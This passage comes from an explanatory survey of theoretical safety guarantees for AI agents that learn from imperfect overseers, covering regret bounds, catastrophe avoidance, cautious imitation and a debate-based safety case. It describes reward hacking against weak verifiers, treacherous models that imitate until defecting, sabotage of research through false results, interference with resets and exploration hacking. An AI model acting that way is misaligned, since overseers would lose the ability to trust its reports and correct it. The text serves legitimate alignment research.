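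Training can push a system towards such errors without intention to deceive. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study models trained with automatic checks, such as tests for computer code. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Training rewards both equally, and because the model generates its own training examples, wrong answers that are already common get more reinforcement. In one simulation, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were wrong.

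The complete training record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so any monitor that relies on it raises false alarms as often as true ones. Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing the number of correct answers, because the same record could have arisen with the correct answers and the errors swapped.

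In one test, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

### What can restore a guarantee

A guarantee needs some information that differs between the two worlds, such as a known limit on where the errors lie. If the designers know that the overseer can be wrong only about scores from 500 to 519, and the overseer's other answers all fit rule 500, 21 rules remain possible. Five well-chosen requests are then enough to identify the right one, if each gets a reliable answer. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a related result for two worlds that differ only on a set of situations where feedback is misleading. With a limited number of questions, no method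 can avoid a certain loss unless it has a way to direct questions to that set.

A second overseer helps if the two have different blind spots. Suppose each is wrong about 2% of requests, independently of the other. They disagree about roughly 3,920 of the 100,000 requests. If a reliable check settles these, only about 40 wrong answers remain, where both overseers made the same error. Adding a third independent overseer and taking the majority vote, with no checks, would leave about 118. But if all the overseers share the same blind spot, they never disagree, and all 2,000 wrong answers remain.

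*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that this limit applies to any number of sources. In its example, one of two options is slightly better, but every source picks between them at random with equal probability. If the difference in the probability of winning is 0.02, each source's answers deviate from the truth by at most 2,000 in total over 100,000 rounds. Any learner has an expected regret of at least 1,000 either when the first option is better or when the second is.

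A reliable second source of feedback can make up for a faulty first one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human comparisons to correct a reward function that may be wrong. Its regret bounds match those for learning from comparisons alone, up to constant factors, so starting with a faulty reward function does little harm if the comparisons are sound.

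The most direct remedy is a check that takes more resources but is always right. In world B, 228 randomly chosen checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of the overseer's errors. If the right rule is among the 1,024, Halving can learn from the checks alone. With 5,000 random checks, the result for random review guarantees that it makes at most 200 errors on average. Without the checks, it would make at least 1,000 errors in one of the worlds.

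Moya and colleagues used checks of this kind to correct the model that had learned to copy hints. Their method reduces the probability of the errors the audits find, but adjusts the update so that it doesn't slow the rise in accepted answers. When they audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct. When they audited only a random quarter, 95.2% were correct. The theoretical guarantee, however, requires the audits to cover every error the model might produce.

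A single trial can sometimes provide information that demonstrations lack. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which a demonstrator always takes an action worth 1/2. The other action is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and the demonstrations are identical in both. A learner that sees only the demonstrations has a regret of at least 1/4 in one of the environments, but trying the other action once would show it which environment it is in. Such a trial is acceptable only if the learner can tolerate the worse result.

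The check must also be free of the original error. An auditor who reads the same misleading log, or has the same unfounded fear of certain requests, will confirm the overseer's mistakes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that take little effort and use partial information with a few that take more effort and use full information. For tasks that people can't judge well even with full information, debate between AI systems is one proposed aid.

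## When some errors cannot be undone

Most of the guarantees so far allow an agent some errors while it learns. This is a problem if a single error can cause a *catastrophe*, meaning harm that no later success can repair, such as a patient's death or the loss of a company's only backup. Suppose every error has a 1% chance of causing one. Halving's 10 errors then carry a risk of nearly 10%. The 589 errors that Hedge's bound allows beyond those of the best rule would make a catastrophe almost certain. If no small group of decisions can do serious harm, ordinary regret bounds may be enough. Otherwise, designers have to limit the total risk over the whole time the agent is in use.

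### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two actions. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, so trial and error cannot guarantee a better than even chance of Heaven.

Sublinear regret does not rule out Hell, because ordinary regret compares policies only in the situations the agent reached. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with sublinear regret on broad enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions at random 1% of the time, and one of them is fatal in a situation that keeps coming up. The agent has a 0.5% chance of taking the fatal action each time the situation comes up, and a 99% chance of taking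 it at least once in 1,000 times.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error or starts over after each episode. Some instead start the agent with a safe policy. Another option is to let the agent ask a human before it acts, so that it can learn about a fatal action without trying it.

### Limiting the total risk

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Let μ_t be the probability that the agent's action at step t causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T decisions is then the product

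μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the overseer's product minus the agent's, both calculated for the situations the agent meets. If the overseer would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, regret is 0.04.

A risk of 1 in 100,000 per decision adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 100,000 decisions, so it isn't enough for the average risk per decision to go to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for *subconstant* regret, which means the total regret goes to zero as the planned number of decisions grows. Later caution can't cancel a risk the agent has already taken, but designers who plan a longer run can choose stricter settings from the start, so that the total regret for the whole run is smaller.

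The agent never observes these probabilities. At most, it could see whether a catastrophe happened, and by then it would be too late to learn from it. Its only feedback is the overseer's answers, and when it asks the overseer, it takes the recommended action. The overseer need not be perfect, but a worse overseer makes the guarantee weaker. Low regret means very little if even the overseer would almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually.

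### Local generalization

An agent that can't afford to ask about every situation has to apply some answers to new ones. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers, so that the distance between two situations measures how different they are. They then assume *local generalization*. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the overseer did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the overseer's by at most

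L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. The agent doesn't need to know L or the n numbers. It only needs to be able to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

This assumption restricts where the overseer's answers can change. If the overseer carries out requests with a score of 699 and refers those with a score of 700, then carrying out a request with a score of 700 must be almost as safe as referring it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, size alone is a bad measure of similarity. A better description would put the two spots far apart.

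Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, any departure from the overseer's answer could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every error. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with a sublinear number of questions, even if the policy class is simple and situations come at random.

### When a limited number of questions is not enough

Local generalization alone is not sufficient either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is sublinear and the overseer's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in some cases the overseer would never cause a catastrophe, but the agent almost certainly will.

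In one such case, every situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range split into equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the edges but becomes slightly risky towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the answer can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others.

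Suppose L = 1, there are 2,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in 100,000 decisions. It knows the safe action in at most half of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 25,000 times. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 4,000 risk of catastrophe, and the average risk is 1 in 8,000. But over 25,000 wrong actions, the agent has less than a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

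The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of the product of T and the number of questions. With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. If there were as many sections as decisions, each wrong action would be so nearly safe that even an agent that is always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The number used in the proof grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, so the agent has to guess in nearly all the sections and the total risk still grows without limit.

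### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The construction works because the overseer's policy could be any combination of answers across the sections. Plaut and colleagues show that subconstant regret is possible if the overseer's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can choose only a distribution of situations that is not too concentrated. At each step, their agent does the following:

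1. A learner such as Hedge, which updates only on randomly reviewed decisions, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar situations it has asked about, and finds the nearest one in which the overseer chose the proposed action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance r away, or there is none, the agent asks. It then takes the overseer's action and adds the new situation to the record.
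4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The learner makes a limited number of wrong proposals, and the check limits the harm from each one. The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the overseer has chosen the same action in a situation at most r away. By local generalization, each such error adds at most L × r to the risk, so the agent's regret is at most L × r times the number of wrong proposals.

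The number of questions is also limited. Some questions come from the random reviews. Others are about situations where the proposal was wrong, and the learner's mistake bound limits the number of these. The rest are about unfamiliar situations where the proposal was right. Any two of these situations with the same right action must be more than r apart, so only a limited number fit in the space of possible situations.

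In the running example, suppose one of the 1,024 rules always matches the overseer, and scale the risk scores from 0 to 1. Let L = 0.01, so copying an answer from the far end of the scale adds at most 1% to the risk. With 5,000 random reviews, Halving makes at most 200 wrong proposals on average. If each added 1% to the risk, the agent would have about a 13% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With the check and r = 0.01, each wrong action adds at most 0.01%, so the expected regret is at most 2%. The check requires at most about 300 more questions on average, 200 for wrong proposals and about 100 for unfamiliar situations.

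The check involves so few situations only because a single number describes each request. About 100 situations fit on a line from 0 to 1 if they must be at least 0.01 apart. On the order of 10,000 fit in a square, and about a million fit in a cube.

### The cost of more dimensions

To keep the number of questions sublinear, designers have to allow a larger distance r when there are more dimensions. Plaut and colleagues (2025) set r to T^(−1/(n+1)). For T = 100,000, this is about 0.02 with two dimensions and 0.35 with ten, so in ten dimensions the agent treats rather different situations as familiar.

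With their settings, the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on total regret contains the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this factor is also the share of decisions on which the agent asks:

| Dimensions n | Share of questions for T = 100,000 | Safety factor for T = 100,000 | T at which both fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 15% | 0.15 | 10¹² |
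| 5 | 38% | 0.38 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 59% | 0.59 | 10⁴⁴ |

Ten numbers are very few for describing a patient or a road, yet even with ten dimensions the agent would ask about more than half of its decisions, and the safety factor would still be 0.59. The full bound also multiplies this factor by L and by d log T, where d is the Littlestone dimension. For d = 10, d log T is about 115, so the bound is informative only if L is small.

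In low dimensions, the 2024 paper's method trades more questions for a lower risk. For n = 2, its formulas give questions on about 32% of decisions and a safety factor of 0.1.

### A continuous threshold

Learning a threshold on a continuous score is easier here than in ordinary online learning. An adversary can make a learner wrong on every decision, but Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can keep its total risk low, because it can make many errors if each one is nearly harmless.

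Their method for this case divides the range of scores into intervals. The agent asks once in each interval and reuses the answer there. If too many situations fall in an interval, the agent splits it in half. The half that contains the earlier question keeps its answer, and the agent asks a new question in the other half the first time a situation falls there. All errors fall in intervals that contain the threshold, and these get shorter with each split. In the running example, with L = 0.01 and 1,000 intervals at the start, the agent asks at most 5,000 questions in 100,000 decisions, and its regret is at most 0.4%.

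### From safety to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be useful. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to cover reward in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. Regret is the overseer's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same point and each then follows its own history.

The proof connects four learning problems through three *reductions*. Each one shows how to turn a solution to one problem into a solution to the next:

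- **From full feedback to occasional feedback.** The designers take a learner that needs an answer to every decision and let it learn only from random reviews.
- **From few errors to low total risk.** They add the check for unfamiliar situations.
- **From low total risk to high reward.** They change nothing. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the overseer.

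The last reduction may be surprising, since doing nothing is often safe but earns little. It works because the agent never observes risks or rewards, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bound on total risk therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including "ending up in situations that the overseer would have avoided". An agent that did nothing while the overseer worked would soon end up in such situations.

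To turn this into a bound on reward, Plaut and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is what the overseer would earn in the overseer's own situations, minus what the overseer's actions would earn in the agent's situations. The risk bound limits how much more likely the agent is to be in bad situations at any step. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so this part is at most T times the risk bound.
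- *Action-based regret* is what the overseer's actions would earn in the agent's situations, minus what the agent's actions earn there. This part is at most the number of wrong actions.

Suppose the running example's figures also apply to the effects of actions, so that copying an answer from the far end of the scale changes the probabilities of the next situation by at most 1%. The agent's expected reward is then at most 200 + 100,000 × 2% = 2,200 below the overseer's, out of a possible 100,000. With the paper's general settings, again ignoring constants, this limit is about 15,000 for two dimensions and 59,000 for ten.

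This also shows why the risk bound has to be subconstant. It gets multiplied by T, so if it stayed at 2% no matter how long the run was, regret would grow in proportion to T.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure the distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. If the detector mistakes a new kind of situation for a familiar one, the agent acts without asking and the limit on harm no longer applies. The agent must also observe everything relevant about its situation and know which class of policies the overseer's policy belongs to. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations by asking.

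### Delegative reinforcement learning

Plaut and colleagues' agent is not guaranteed to do better than the overseer. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can approach the best possible policy even if the overseer rarely acts optimally. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the overseer, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. After delegating, it sees the overseer's action and the result.

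The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the overseer:

- They never take an action that reduces the best reward attainable in the long run, so they never enter a trap.
- In every situation, they take a long-term optimal action with a probability of more than ε.

In an environment without traps, even an overseer who acts at random can qualify. An agent that always delegated to such an overseer would do badly, so the agent has to learn from the overseer which actions are safe and work out for itself which are best.

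The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the overseer's behaviour. At the start of each time interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the overseer might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the overseer takes only safe actions, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the overseer. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which is lower when the agent has to plan further ahead.

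The agent resolves doubtful cases by delegating to the overseer. Suppose the agent wants to transfer some data because this is the best action under one hypothesis, but under a second hypothesis the overseer would never do it. If the overseer makes the transfer, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis. If the overseer repeatedly does something else, the first becomes less likely, because under it the overseer would make the transfer with probability greater than ε.

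Kosoy's analysis gives less weight to later rewards, so it measures time by the *horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter. Average regret is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the horizon, and the number of delegations is proportional to that root. Ignoring all other factors, a horizon of 100,000 steps gives an average regret of 0.06 and about 18 delegations.

The other factors are large, however. The regret bound is proportional to N^1.5, which is 32,768 for 1,024 hypotheses. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound only falls below the maximum possible regret once the horizon reaches around 10²⁰ steps, even ignoring its unspecified constant. The analysis also only covers finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions.

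The requirement that the overseer never enter a trap is also demanding. A surgeon or pilot who makes one fatal error in a career does not meet it. In Plaut and colleagues' framework, such an overseer only lowers the standard that the agent has to match.

### The cautious imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) removes the need to measure similarity between situations. Its agent tries to imitate an overseer whose choices may be partly random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment can be of any kind and never resets. The agent starts with a finite or infinite list of models of the overseer, one of which must be exactly right, and gives each a prior probability.

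At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each model using the overseer's past choices.
2. It selects the *top models*. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designers.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it.
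4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the leftover probability to ask the overseer, who then chooses the action.

For example, suppose there are two top models. One gives probability 0.9 to the overseer carrying out a request and 0.1 to the overseer referring it. The other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The agent carries out the request with probability 0.6, refers it with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If any top model gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes that action without asking.

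### Three guarantees for the imitator

The method is safe only while the true model is among the top models. By Theorem 2, there is a probability of at least 1 − α/w that it always is, where w is the true model's prior probability. For w = 1/1,024 and α = 0.00001, this bound is about 99%.

The proof uses the fact that a model whose probability is at least α is always a top model, so the only danger is that the true model's probability falls below α. The reciprocal of the true model's probability starts at 1,024 and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 100,000 is at most 1,024/100,000, or about 1%.

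Theorem 1 limits the questions. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of actions, the expected sum of the cubes θ_t³ over all time is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The agent may keep asking forever, but less and less often. If θ_t were 1/√t, for instance, the cubes of θ_t would add up to only 2.6 over an infinite run, although the agent would ask about 630 questions in the first 100,000 steps.

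Theorem 5 bounds the probability of any event under the agent, including a harmful one, in terms of its probability under the overseer. While the true model is a top model, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the overseer would, and asking adds at most θ_t times the overseer's probability. Any action is therefore at most 1 + θ_t times as likely as it would be if the overseer were in charge. These factors multiply over time, but Theorem 1 limits how large they can be. The less likely an event is under the overseer, the lower the bound, and an event that the overseer would never cause has a probability of zero under the agent. The bound applies only while the true model stays among the top models, so an additional risk of up to α/w remains.

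The theorem covers any event, however harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because earlier work on imitation assumes a limit on how bad an outcome can be. If people almost never let something happen, they may have a very good reason. But the guarantee holds only if an action has the same effect whether the agent or the overseer chose it.

### The guarantees and a toy example

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the overseer says "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves if the choices clearly don't follow the pattern they want.

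In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked an average of 487 questions per run. A client needs a restaurant in three-eighths of the steps, so the questions covered about 4% of the choices. No client left in any run.

The theorems guarantee almost nothing for this example. With 17 actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the cap on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but even an agent that asked at every step would reach only 32,768. For a run of this length, Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only if the event's probability under the overseer is less than one divided by a number with over 10¹⁹ digits. The gap between the cap and the observed number of questions suggests the proof is very loose, at least for easy cases. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the cubic dependence on 1/α can be improved.

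### Models that fail at the worst moment

In the online post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and colleagues present the result as a defence against treacherous models. Such a model has its own goals and imitates the overseer perfectly until an error would serve those goals. The agent defends against this by asking the overseer whenever the top models disagree.

One commenter objected that this could take far too many questions. Suppose only one of N models is right, and each of the others makes a single error, each at a different time. The agent can't tell a treacherous model's error from a correct warning by the true model, so it has to ask every time. The same difficulty forces a KWIK learner to ask 1,023 questions about 1,024 thresholds, but here the models could be trillion-bit computer programs, so N could be astronomically large.

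One of the paper's authors replied that most wrong models would not be so well coordinated. Each early answer should eliminate a large share of them, so the number of early questions grows only with the logarithm of N. The number of later questions depends on how much prior probability the treacherous models have compared with the true one.

Another commenter sketched an algorithm for overseers who always give the same answer in the same situation. Suppose the treacherous models have a total prior probability of at most b, and the true model has at least w. The agent follows the more probable answer only if it leads by more than b or no remaining model disagrees. Otherwise, it asks the overseer. Treacherous models alone can't create a lead of more than b. The agent asks roughly log(1/b) + b/w questions, or about 1,000 for b = 0.001 and w = 0.000001.

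The ratio b/w therefore matters most, and the participants disagreed about its size. If the shortest treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the true model, the ratio could be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, which would make the method useless. The author doubted that a treacherous program would be so much shorter, because it has to predict the overseer correctly and determine when to stop. The first commenter answered that the true model may not be the shortest way to make those predictions, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

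Even with a small ratio, the agent would have to run many models at once, which could take a lot of computation. Asking must also be safe. A car at full speed may not have time to wait for an answer, and if many systems stopped to ask at the same moment, the pause could do harm.

### If no model is exactly right

All three approaches assume realizability. The overseer's policy must be in Plaut and colleagues' class, the true environment and overseer must be among Kosoy's hypotheses, and the true model must be on Cohen and colleagues' list. A computer model of a person is unlikely to be exact, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is often unrealistic.

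An error in the list can stop the agent from asking when it should. Suppose an overseer refers all payments on the last day of the financial year, but every model on the list ignores the date. The top models may then agree almost completely that the agent should make a payment on that day. The agent asks only when they disagree, so it will probably make the payment.

One reply is to use a very large class of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest all computer programs that run within a certain time limit, with lower prior probabilities for longer programs. They also note in their post that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which avoids the puzzles that arise when an agent has to model a world that contains the agent.

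But a larger class leaves less prior probability, w, for the true model, and the bounds depend heavily on w. The designers should set α well below w, so the cap in Theorem 1 grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Each additional bit in the true model's description halves w and multiplies the cap by about 16. The designers also have to estimate w to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how.

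They suggest two partial remedies. The agent could begin with a period in which the overseer makes every decision, which should rule out many models and raise the probability of the true one. If no model is exact, it may be enough that the best approximation rarely causes harmful events. They consider this plausible but don't prove it.

Another critic in the online discussion complained that the paper assumed away the main problem, because nobody can guarantee that a trained neural network reasons like a perfect Bayesian. Others pointed out that the paper's Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which selects among models that may be treacherous. The critic withdrew the complaint, but still thought most of the danger lies in the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

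## Whether the guarantees hold for trained neural networks

Hedge keeps one weight for each candidate rule, which is practical for 1,024 rules but not for a neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and no computer could run Hedge with a weight for each. If each setting counts as a candidate rule, ln N is about 11 billion, and Hedge's regret bound for 100,000 decisions is about 24 million. The bound would fall below the number of decisions only after about 5.5 billion decisions.

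Developers train neural networks by methods for which nobody has a comparable proof, so whether the guarantees carry over is partly an empirical question.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which low regret would be most of what safety requires. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state the condition with three quantities:

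- ρ is the most that a single decision can change the total value of the outcome.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers retrain it on the latest data.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Christiano's definition of ρ assumes that an *aligned* system, one that does what its overseers want, makes all later decisions. So ρ includes the long-term effects of one error but not those of further errors, much like the recovery cost u in imitation learning.

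The goal is a total value within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. In the running example, let ρ be the loss from one error. Ignoring constants, the goal allows these gaps:

| Latency k | Gap after 100,000 decisions, in errors | Decisions until the gap is 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 1 million |
| 60 | 18,974 | 36 million |
| 500 | no guarantee | 2.5 billion |

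This target is loose, since the delay bounds for Hedge grow only with the square root of the delay. Designers can also reduce ρ. Capping each payment an agent makes at £100 instead of £10,000 may shrink the gap in pounds a hundredfold.

The setting excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people, but it still allows serious harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make that world much worse if people didn't understand what the steps added up to. More training would not help, because the feedback would be wrong. He uses the setting to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of rare, disastrous failures.

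### Why continued training would be enough

If the developers can calculate how each possible decision affects the total outcome, and they retrain after every decision, the argument behind DAgger's guarantee applies with an aligned system in place of the overseer. Handing one more decision to the trained system lowers the total value by the difference in value between the two systems' choices at that step, which is at most ρ. These differences add up to the trained system's regret against the aligned one in the situations that the trained system reaches. An algorithm with regret of order √T for losses between 0 and 1 therefore has a gap of order ρ√T.

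The regret bound requires no separate assumption about new kinds of situation. If the requests change, the system may do badly until the developers retrain it on the new ones, but the bound already includes those losses.

### Where the argument stops being a proof

The usual training method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which moves the network's parameters a small step in the direction that most quickly reduces the latest loss. SGD has a regret bound if the loss is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

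With a convex loss, the excess loss over any better setting of the parameters is at most the slope times the distance to that setting. Each step therefore brings the parameters closer to the better setting by an amount that depends on the excess loss, apart from a small overshoot. The distance can't fall below zero, which limits the total excess. If D is the starting distance, G the steepest slope and η the step size, regret is at most

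D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

and the best η makes this DG√T.

The loss of a neural network is not convex. Suppose the loss depends on a single parameter and has two minima, one with a loss of 0.4 and one with a loss of 0. If SGD starts at the first minimum, the slope is zero and the parameter never moves, so the regret over 100,000 decisions is 40,000. Christiano acknowledges that little is provable about SGD for neural networks, but he expects a similar bound to hold in practice as long as SGD can easily find an aligned model.

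Another difficulty is that the comparator changes as the system learns, because Christiano compares the system with an aligned model of about the same ability. Ordinary regret bounds use a fixed comparator, and bounds on tracking regret get weaker with every change. He thinks similar methods could handle the changing comparator. One could instead use the most capable aligned model from the end of training as the comparator throughout, though he expects this to be harder.

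Finally, nobody can calculate the true effect of each decision. The best option may depend on facts that emerge years later. A decision's effect can also depend on the other decisions. For example, a wrong character in a computer program hardly matters if the rest of the program is already broken. Christiano therefore settles for a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what the overseers know, instead of on every possible sequence.

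### Two views of gradient descent

In a 2018 online discussion of his research plans, Christiano argued that the evidence so far was consistent with SGD achieving a regret bound in practice. If a network does badly on new data, developers can train it on that data and repeat until it does well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed that training for a behaviour produces that behaviour. He expected networks to contain "squiggles", odd responses to special inputs that look like ordinary training data. He cited adversarial examples as evidence. These are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. A system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal will tend to produce such unusual inputs for itself.

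Christiano replied that the developers would be training on exactly those inputs. He thought the hard case was a failure that prevents its own correction, as when a system dismantles the process meant to correct it. For that case, he hoped to find models that stay far from anything irreversible.

A regret bound can hold even if a system has many squiggles, provided each one causes only a small loss and is then corrected. The two views therefore differ most about systems for which a single failure could be impossible to recover from. For those systems, even a proven regret bound would be too weak.

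### Regret that falls due after deployment

Wei Dai asked in the same discussion whether a system could use up its regret in training. If total regret is bounded and the system has already reached the bound, it should incur very little more in deployment, however much the situations change.

Halving shows how this could work. It makes at most 10 errors on the 1,024 thresholds. Ten well-chosen requests are enough to identify the right rule, and the agent makes no errors after that.

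Christiano agreed with the reasoning but called the plan "extremely infeasible" for a trained model. Developers would need to know the exact bound, which they don't, and to find every mistake the model could make.

Wei Dai answered that the unused part of the bound is then a problem. If the bound is 589 and the agent's regret in training was 89, the bound still allows the agent to get the next 500 requests wrong while the best rule gets them right. At ten requests a second, this would take less than a minute, and a reviewer who needs an hour would not have corrected any of them.

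Christiano accepted that a model could fail 1,000 times in a row. He wanted the bound for tasks that a system can repeat safely, such as searching for inputs on which another model behaves badly. If a search fails, the developers can correct the searcher and try again, and 1,001 runs may still be a tiny fraction of all training. A searcher that fails 10% of the time wastes 10% of the searches, which is much less serious than a 10% chance of disaster. But if an agent makes payments, each of the 500 errors causes a real loss.

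Wei Dai was still concerned that a system might incur the remaining regret allowed by its bound long after deployment, when AI systems think much faster than people can give feedback. The developers would then have to slow the systems down, and perhaps lose to less careful competitors, or carry on without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that a system could incur this regret at any time, but noted that every machine learning system has this problem. A system that doesn't depend on human judgement has the advantage of getting new training data directly from the world. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that his approach, if it worked at all, could reduce the human's part to answering small questions or remove it altogether.

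### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched one that relies on a regret bound. It concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

The agent may be too capable for people to judge its work directly, so the developers train it through *debate*. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a model of a human judge decides which one wins. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

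The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When both play in this way, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on *online training*, in which the developers keep training the system while it is in use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the system every k steps with the same reward as before. The pressure to be truthful therefore stays the same even if the questions change.

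In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total shortfall would be of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Imperfect training adds the second term to Christiano's target. If ε′ is 1% and ρ is one error, this term comes to 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. It grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never goes to zero. With a latency of 1, the second term exceeds the first after 10,000 decisions, and from then on the quality of the original training matters more than the speed of correction.

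### Why a low error rate might be enough

Buhl and colleagues support the fourth claim by restricting what the agent can do. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, and use the paper only if it passes several further debates. A separate copy of the system advises staff but can't run code, and would need its own safety case.

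Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They then argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the reset.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The expected number of errors is 10. If errors occur independently, the chance of 50 or more is negligible. But the agent could instead make no errors in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but its sabotage would succeed in 20% of runs. A limit on the average error rate alone cannot rule this out, so the safety case also needs evidence about how errors cluster.

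The resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading its sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

When a few errors can do great harm, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. For such cases, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any of them, which resembles asking the overseer before a dangerous action. They also suggest finding methods that reveal the contexts in which a model would behave badly, and training on those contexts in advance. They are "far from confident" that either will work, but they think that careful early use of AI for safety research could be low-stakes.

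### The missing exploration guarantee

Training by reward can reinforce only what a model tries. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

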